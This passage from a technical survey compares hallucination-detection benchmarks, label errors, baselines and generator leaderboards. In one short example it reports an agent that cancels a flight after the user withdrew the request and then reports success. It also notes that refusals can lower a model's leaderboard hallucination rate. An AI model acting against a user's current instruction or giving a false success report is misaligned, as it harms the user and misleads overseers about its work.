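VeriTrail's error stages lack human labels, but *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides labels of this kind for agents' work. People marked the step responsible for the hallucination in 693 records from seven agent frameworks. The best model tested identified that step 41.1% of the time, and 11.6% of the time when the error involved using a tool. The study didn't test VeriTrail, and an agent's steps are less uniform than the stages of a summary, but the low scores are a reason to check automatically identified error locations before relying on them.

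More recent benchmarks also cover this task. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses 148 agent records whose errors were annotated independently of the detector, and *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) includes a score for finding the turn where an error began. Their definitions often cover more than closed-domain hallucination. For instance, *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) counts an agent as hallucinating if it skips a required step or acts outside its role, even when everything it writes is correct.

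*Tracing the Cascade* (2026) describes a system that locates errors by editing a suspect step and rerunning the agent from there. If the answer becomes correct, the step probably caused the failure. This tests cause more directly than VeriTrail, which can only show where support for a claim disappears, but it requires a working copy of the agent and a known correct answer.

Sometimes an agent makes an error by following an instruction that the user has since withdrawn. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces text back through an agent's conversation, gives an example in which a user asks to cancel a flight and then changes their mind, but the agent cancels it anyway and reports success. Tracing the report leads to the user's original request, so every step looks sound. To find the mistake, a checker has to notice the later message that the agent ignored.

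## Choosing benchmarks and baselines for a comparison

A detector can look excellent on one benchmark and barely useful on another. Much of the difference comes from which outputs each benchmark's builders kept and which models generated them.

### What the main benchmarks contain

The table lists the main human-labeled benchmarks. The last row, HaluEval, is there for contrast, because a model wrote its errors on request.

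| Benchmark | Task | Size | Generators | Typical source | Unit labeled | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact (SOTA subset) | News summaries | Two parts of LLM-AggreFact | Fine-tuned T5, BART and PEGASUS | News articles | Summary | Varies by part |
| TofuEval | Summaries of dialogues on a given topic | Two parts of LLM-AggreFact | GPT-3.5, Vicuna, WizardLM and others | Transcripts | Sentence | Varies by part |
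| LLM-AggreFact | Eleven datasets of several kinds | About 59,700 rows | Many, plus human writers | Mixed | Mostly sentences or claims | Varies by dataset |
| RAGTruth | Answers, summaries, text from structured data | 17,790 responses | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three Llama 2 models, Mistral-7B | 381 words on average | Span | 43% of responses |
| FaithBench | Summaries | 750 summaries | Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Short passages | Span | 53% unwanted, 73% with benign and questionable |
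| TRIVIA+ | Question answering | 3,224 answers | Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B, an unnamed commercial model | Median about 500 words, longest about 16,000 | Sentence | 35% of answers |
| FABLES+ | Book summaries | 734 claims | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | 118,000 tokens on average | Claim | 14% |
| DiverseSumm+ | Answers from a news collection | 560 claims | GraphRAG with GPT-4o | 1.19 million tokens in total | Claim | 26% |
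| HaluEval (questions) | Question answering | 20,000 items | GPT-3.5, told to write wrong answers | About 60 words | Answer | 50%, by design |

The benchmarks overlap. LLM-AggreFact began with ten datasets, and its leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, announces that another has been added. The collection includes RAGTruth and TofuEval, so a paper that reports scores on all three counts some items twice. It also includes WiCE, whose claims were written by people, so WiCE doesn't test how well a detector finds a model's mistakes.

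An average book in FABLES+ is several times longer than the longest source in TRIVIA+, although Chen and colleagues describe TRIVIA+ as having the longest sources in the literature. TRIVIA+ is still the better choice for testing ordinary RAG answers, because it has far more sources than FABLES+, which has 22 books.

None of the named generators is newer than 2024. VeriGray, the dataset by Ding and colleagues, is a useful addition because it includes GPT-5.

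Some benchmarks also have labeling rules that a detector's user would not guess. In one part of RAGTruth, models describe a business from a structured record. If the field for outdoor seating was empty and the response said the business had no outdoor seating, annotators counted that as a hallucination. Niu and colleagues tagged these spans, as well as added details that may be true, so that other researchers can treat them differently. They also matched their judges' prompts to the rule about empty fields. A judge that isn't given this rule will lose points when it treats an empty field as a "no".

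### Errors written on request

HaluEval's incorrect answers come from GPT-3.5, which was told to write them. This is much cheaper than finding and labeling errors that models make in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues ran six detectors on HaluEval and on three benchmarks of hallucinations that models produced without being told to. One of those three, Dolly (NC), has answers from seven models to 100 questions. The table shows F1 on hallucinated answers. The published scores imply what share of answers are hallucinated, and the "flag everything" row is calculated from that share.

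| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth, questions | Dolly (NC) | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT (GPT-4-mini) | 0.870 | 0.342 | 0.664 | 0.614 |
| SelfCheckGPT (Claude) | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| Zero-shot judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
| Few-shot judge | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.646 | 0.692 |
| Optimized judge | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.645 | 0.670 |
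| Fine-tuned detector | 0.996 | 0.671 | not reported | 0.663 |

The fine-tuned detector is nearly perfect on HaluEval and mediocre on the organic errors. When Chen and colleagues plotted the answers by similarity of meaning, HaluEval's wrong answers were separate from its right ones, while the organic hallucinations were mixed in with the faithful answers. The detector may have learned how GPT-3.5 words a deliberately wrong answer, which it could do without using the source.

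Part of the gap between the columns comes from differences in base rate. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with about 18% of the RAGTruth test answers, and a higher base rate raises F1. The zero-shot judge's balanced accuracy is 81.5% on HaluEval and 82.5% on RAGTruth, so HaluEval's prompted errors were no easier for it to detect. The fine-tuned detector's published precision and recall imply a balanced accuracy of 99.6% on HaluEval, about 81% on RAGTruth and 74% on TRIVIA+. Prompted errors therefore inflate the scores of trained detectors the most, and a comparison on HaluEval would greatly overstate the value of training.

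### The plain judge on TRIVIA+

On TRIVIA+, the zero-shot judge did as well as the three methods that used labels, even though Chen and colleagues had tuned the thresholds of SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned detector on the test answers. The judge only answers yes or no, so it had no threshold to tune.

The judge had a well-written prompt that, much like the annotators' guidelines, allowed anything that follows directly from the source and exempted remarks that make no factual claim. Chen and colleagues note that prompted judges had done worse than trained detectors in earlier work, and they attribute the improvement to better models and their own careful prompt.

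The trained competitor was also not very strong. LettuceDetect, which is much smaller, scored higher than every detector in the table on RAGTruth's questions. The table's results are a good reason to include a plain judge in any comparison, but they don't show that training is pointless.

### Benchmarks built from hard cases

Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from articles whose summaries had often caused disagreement among a group of automatic detectors. Selecting articles this way makes good use of annotators' time, but it lowers those detectors' scores.

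Suppose five detectors label a large set of summaries, and researchers keep only the summaries where the detectors split three to two. Either two or three detectors are right on each remaining summary, so their average accuracy on the benchmark must fall between 40% and 60%, even if each was right 95% of the time on the full set. FaithBench selected whole articles instead of single summaries, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

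The detectors used to select the summaries were three trained models (True-NLI, TrueTeacher and Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open), plus GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 with a step-by-step prompt. Other detectors have an advantage over these, though probably a modest one, since most detectors do poorly on the same summaries. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings of detectors and of generators don't reflect rankings on ordinary samples.

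### Four benchmarks side by side

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compares the same detectors on four sets of human-labeled summaries. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy when it judged the whole summary at once. An asterisk marks a FaithBench score from a detector that was used in selecting FaithBench's articles.

| Detector | AggreFact (SOTA) | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval, meetings | FaithBench |
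|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, large | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| HHEM-1.0-Open | 78.9% | 53.4% | 56.5% | 50.5% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6%* |
| TrueTeacher | 77.6% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 53.3%* |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, FACTS prompt | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5%* |
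| o3-mini, step-by-step prompt | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

On AggreFact, whose summaries come from models that predate ChatGPT, the best detector scores only ten points higher than the worst. HHEM-1.0-Open, which has 184 million parameters, scores nearly as well as GPT-4o there, but about 30 points lower on RAGTruth's summaries. Older detectors seem to have suited the cruder errors of older generators, so a good AggreFact score is weak evidence of how well a detector works today.

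FaithBench also changes which prompt scores higher. GPT-4o averages two points more with the step-by-step prompt than with the FACTS prompt on the other three benchmarks, but scores three points less on FaithBench. This may be because GPT-4o was used in choosing the articles. However, o3-mini, which was not used in the selection, shows the same reversal. Either the selection lowers the score of any model given the step-by-step prompt, or the prompt makes models too lenient toward subtle errors.

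There is little sign that training on RAGTruth gave HHEM-2.1-Open an advantage on that benchmark. It gained 11 points over its predecessor on RAGTruth and 13 on TofuEval.

Scores also depend on the unit of judgment. When the researchers split the summaries into claims, AlignScore's score on RAGTruth rose from 52.8% to 67.9%, while Bespoke-MiniCheck's fell from 79.4% to 73.3%. A comparison that tests only one unit will favor the detectors that work better with that unit.

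### Errors in the benchmark labels

Seo and colleagues checked how many benchmark labels are wrong. They started with LLM-AggreFact's eleven datasets and three others, then used a language model to discard unverifiable statements, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", which removed about 42% of the examples. From the rest, they sampled 1,749 items, split about evenly between those labeled supported and unsupported.

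Four language models judged every item, and at least one of them disagreed with the human label on 40% of the items. Three judge prompts then checked whether the dissenting model's reasoning was complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 items for people to review.

| Finding | Items | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Original label wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Original label right, model wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

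The corrections mostly changed labels from unsupported to supported. Among the items from AggreFact's CNN articles, the number labeled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 and the number labeled supported rose from 47 to 62, with 12 set aside as ambiguous. Annotators who sometimes missed the supporting passage would produce this pattern. Sampling equal numbers of each label also magnifies the problem. If only a tenth of a dataset is unsupported, a few careless "unsupported" labels can make up a large part of that class. For this and other reasons, Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined 16% to the full benchmarks.

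Cleaning the labels changed the rankings. The table shows macro F1 for five of the nine detectors, all without examples in the prompt.

| Detector | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Ambiguous items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
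| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

The way the ambiguous items were selected explains their low scores better than inconsistent labeling across benchmarks, the cause Seo and colleagues suggest. Inconsistent labels should push scores toward the 50 that guessing would give, not down to 9. An item could enter the ambiguous set only if a strong language model had disagreed with its label, so other strong models will tend to disagree with that label too. Bespoke-MiniCheck may score highest on these items because it is least like those models. Removing the items was therefore bound to help o1 more than Bespoke-MiniCheck.

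Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, relabeled 2,675 of RAGTruth's test responses and found errors in the opposite direction. A language model flagged the labels of 1,546 responses as wrong, and two of the researchers reviewed those. The new labels mark 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the original ones. The researchers also checked 70 of the unflagged labels and found over 98% correct, but with a sample that small, the true error rate among the unflagged labels could be as high as about 8%.

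On the new labels, LettuceDetect has a precision of 91%, a recall of only 55% and an F1 of 0.68. Its large version had an F1 of 0.79 on the original labels. Vectara's commercial detector has an F1 of 0.72 on the new labels. If the 1.68 refers to responses, about 59% of them are now labeled as hallucinated, and flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.74. Both detectors have a lower F1 than that, although they are much more precise.

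LLM judges also disagree with many of RAGTruth's "clean" labels. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) had three judges check 176 answers in which the original annotators had found nothing wrong. A Qwen model labeled 74% of them hallucinated, a Llama model 78% and a Gemma model 98%. The paper concludes that its data can't show whether the annotators missed errors or the judges were too strict. Both probably happened, given how much the judges' rates differ.

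For now, it seems best to report RAGTruth results on both the original and the revised labels, so that readers can see whether a new detector wins only on the labels its own developers revised.

### Baselines that don't read the text

Detectors can score well on a benchmark that mixes tasks by recognizing the task instead of the errors. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, using RAGTruth responses from Llama-2-7B. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the texts the model wrote from structured data, but in only about half of its answers and summaries. A rule that flags every text from structured data and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71. The detector ReDeEP reaches 0.73 to 0.75, and the detector SAPLMA reaches 0.70.

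Most of ReDeEP's apparent ability to detect hallucinations disappears when each task is scored separately. The token version has an AUROC of 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on texts from structured data, which is worse than chance. Its overall AUROC is higher than all three because the detector separates the tasks from each other. Dubanowska and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify, without error, whether a prompt used structured data from the model's hidden states.

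The generator's identity is just as revealing. In RAGTruth's question-answering part, the hallucination rate runs from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Niu and colleagues' published counts make it possible to build a rule from the task and the generator alone:

- Flag every text from structured data by Mistral-7B or a Llama 2 model.
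- Flag every answer by Llama-2-7B.
- Flag every summary by Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B.

This rule doesn't use the text of the responses, but it would have a balanced accuracy, and therefore an AUROC, of about 0.76 on the full dataset. That is slightly above what Chen and colleagues measured for ReDeEP on all the test responses, though well below LettuceDetect's 0.86.

TRIVIA+ has a similar weakness, because its answers to DROP questions are unfaithful much more often than the rest. Flagging all the DROP answers and no others gives a balanced accuracy of 64%. ReDeEP did worse than this rule, with an AUROC of at most 0.60 on TRIVIA+. The zero-shot judge did clearly better, at 77%.

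A comparison should include a baseline that flags everything and one that predicts from the task and generator alone. Reporting each task separately, as Niu and colleagues did, also prevents a detector from scoring well just by telling tasks apart. Each detector should also be run with the source removed, because a detector whose score hardly changes isn't detecting closed-domain hallucination.

### Running the comparison

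The most informative baseline for an elaborate method is often a single prompt to the same model. Yu and colleagues' detector, RT4CHART, checks claims window by window. With GPT-4o mini, it had an F1 of 0.776 on RAGTruth++, an earlier relabeling of 408 responses. The paper's abstract reports this as an 83% improvement over the strongest baseline, Vectara's detector, which scored 0.424. But in a separate test in the same paper, one direct prompt to GPT-4o mini scored 0.727, so most of the improvement comes from using a language model as a judge at all. The pipeline helped much more with locating the errors, with a span F1 of 0.40 compared with 0.08 for the direct prompt.

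A comparison should also test language-model judges with worked examples in the prompt. Seo and colleagues gave the same nine examples to 12 language models, and all but one improved. The macro F1 of o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result in their study. They used three examples for each label and checked the reasoning in all of them. Chen and colleagues found that three examples made almost no difference on TRIVIA+, but they had picked theirs at random from cases the judge had gotten wrong.

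Every judge should get the same prompt, with the definition of support that the annotators used. This isn't entirely fair, since different models do best with different templates. Researchers who want to tune the prompts should make the same number of tuning attempts for each judge, use the same development data, and report the untuned scores too. Researchers comparing methods should run them all on the same underlying model if possible. Otherwise a new pipeline can score higher just because it uses a newer model.

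Thresholds, prompts and settings need to come from data outside the test set, ideally from another dataset. ReDeEP doesn't train on labels, but its score still depended on the data used to choose its settings. With Llama-3-8B, its AUROC on the Dolly data was 0.62 when Dubanowska and colleagues chose the settings on that data, and 0.50 when they chose them on RAGTruth. They also used RAGTruth to train classifiers on hidden states, and these did little better than chance on SQuAD, another question-answering dataset.

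All detectors should receive the same source text. If the longest sources don't fit in one detector's input, the paper should report how many items this affects and score every detector twice, once on all items and once on the items that fit in full for every detector. Dropping the long items for all detectors would hide that weakness, and giving a detector a default score on them, as Chen and colleagues did for ReDeEP, mixes accuracy with memory limits.

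Researchers also need a benchmark whose labels are as fine-grained as the output they want to test. *CORTEX* describes RAGTruth as the only public RAG benchmark with human-marked spans fine enough to score individual tokens. For its other test set, HalluRAG, *CORTEX* labels every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. A detector that correctly flags only the unsupported phrase "after a recount" would therefore lose points on HalluRAG for not flagging the rest of the sentence.

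A comparison should report the compute each detector needs alongside its accuracy, counting every step of the process. In the four-benchmark comparison, HHEM-2.1-Open has only 110 million parameters, but its claim-level scores depend on Llama 3.3 70B to extract the claims. Anyone who wants those scores has to run the larger model too, and might do better to use it as the judge.

### Leaderboards of generators

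Vectara has published two versions of its leaderboard of generators, both scored by HHEM. The original has covered more than 130 models, tested on articles with a median length of about 217 words. The revised version has over 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, in areas such as law, medicine and finance. A commercial version of HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

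HHEM's mistakes can greatly distort these rates. The original leaderboard used HHEM-2.1-Open, which had a balanced accuracy of 64.4% on RAGTruth's summaries. At that accuracy, a true difference of ten points between two generators would appear as about three points, even if HHEM were equally accurate on both.

On the revised leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has the lowest reported hallucination rate, 3.3%, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 are all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro is at 13.6%. With so many articles, chance would move the 3.3% by only about 0.4 points either way, but a larger sample doesn't correct the detector's errors. The true rate would be zero if every flag were a false alarm, and 5.4% if there were no false alarms and HHEM caught 61% of hallucinated summaries, as the commercial version did on Yu and colleagues' labels.

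Surprisingly, some of the strongest models do badly. They may really add more information that isn't in the source, perhaps because they make inferences despite the prompt telling them not to. They may also paraphrase more freely, and HHEM may wrongly flag some of the paraphrases as errors. We would need human labels on these summaries to tell which it is, and Vectara's announcement doesn't include any.

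Rates were also generally higher than on the original leaderboard, which Vectara takes as a sign that the new articles are harder to summarize. The articles are probably also harder for HHEM to check, and more false alarms on long technical manuals would raise the measured rates too.

Refusals also affect the order of models on Vectara's leaderboard, because they don't count against a model. Vectara publishes each model's answer rate and limited its list of the top 25 to models that answered at least 95% of the time, but refusing even 5% of the articles can lower a model's hallucination rate. If a model with a 5% hallucination rate refused the hardest 5% of the articles, and 40% of those summaries would have contained errors, its rate would fall to 3.2%.

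Summary length also affects the comparison, because every extra sentence is another chance for an error. Vectara lists the average length of each model's summaries but doesn't adjust the rates for it.

A company choosing between two or three generators can use the leaderboard to draw up a shortlist. It should then have people label a few hundred of each generator's summaries of the company's own documents, without telling them which generator wrote which summary.
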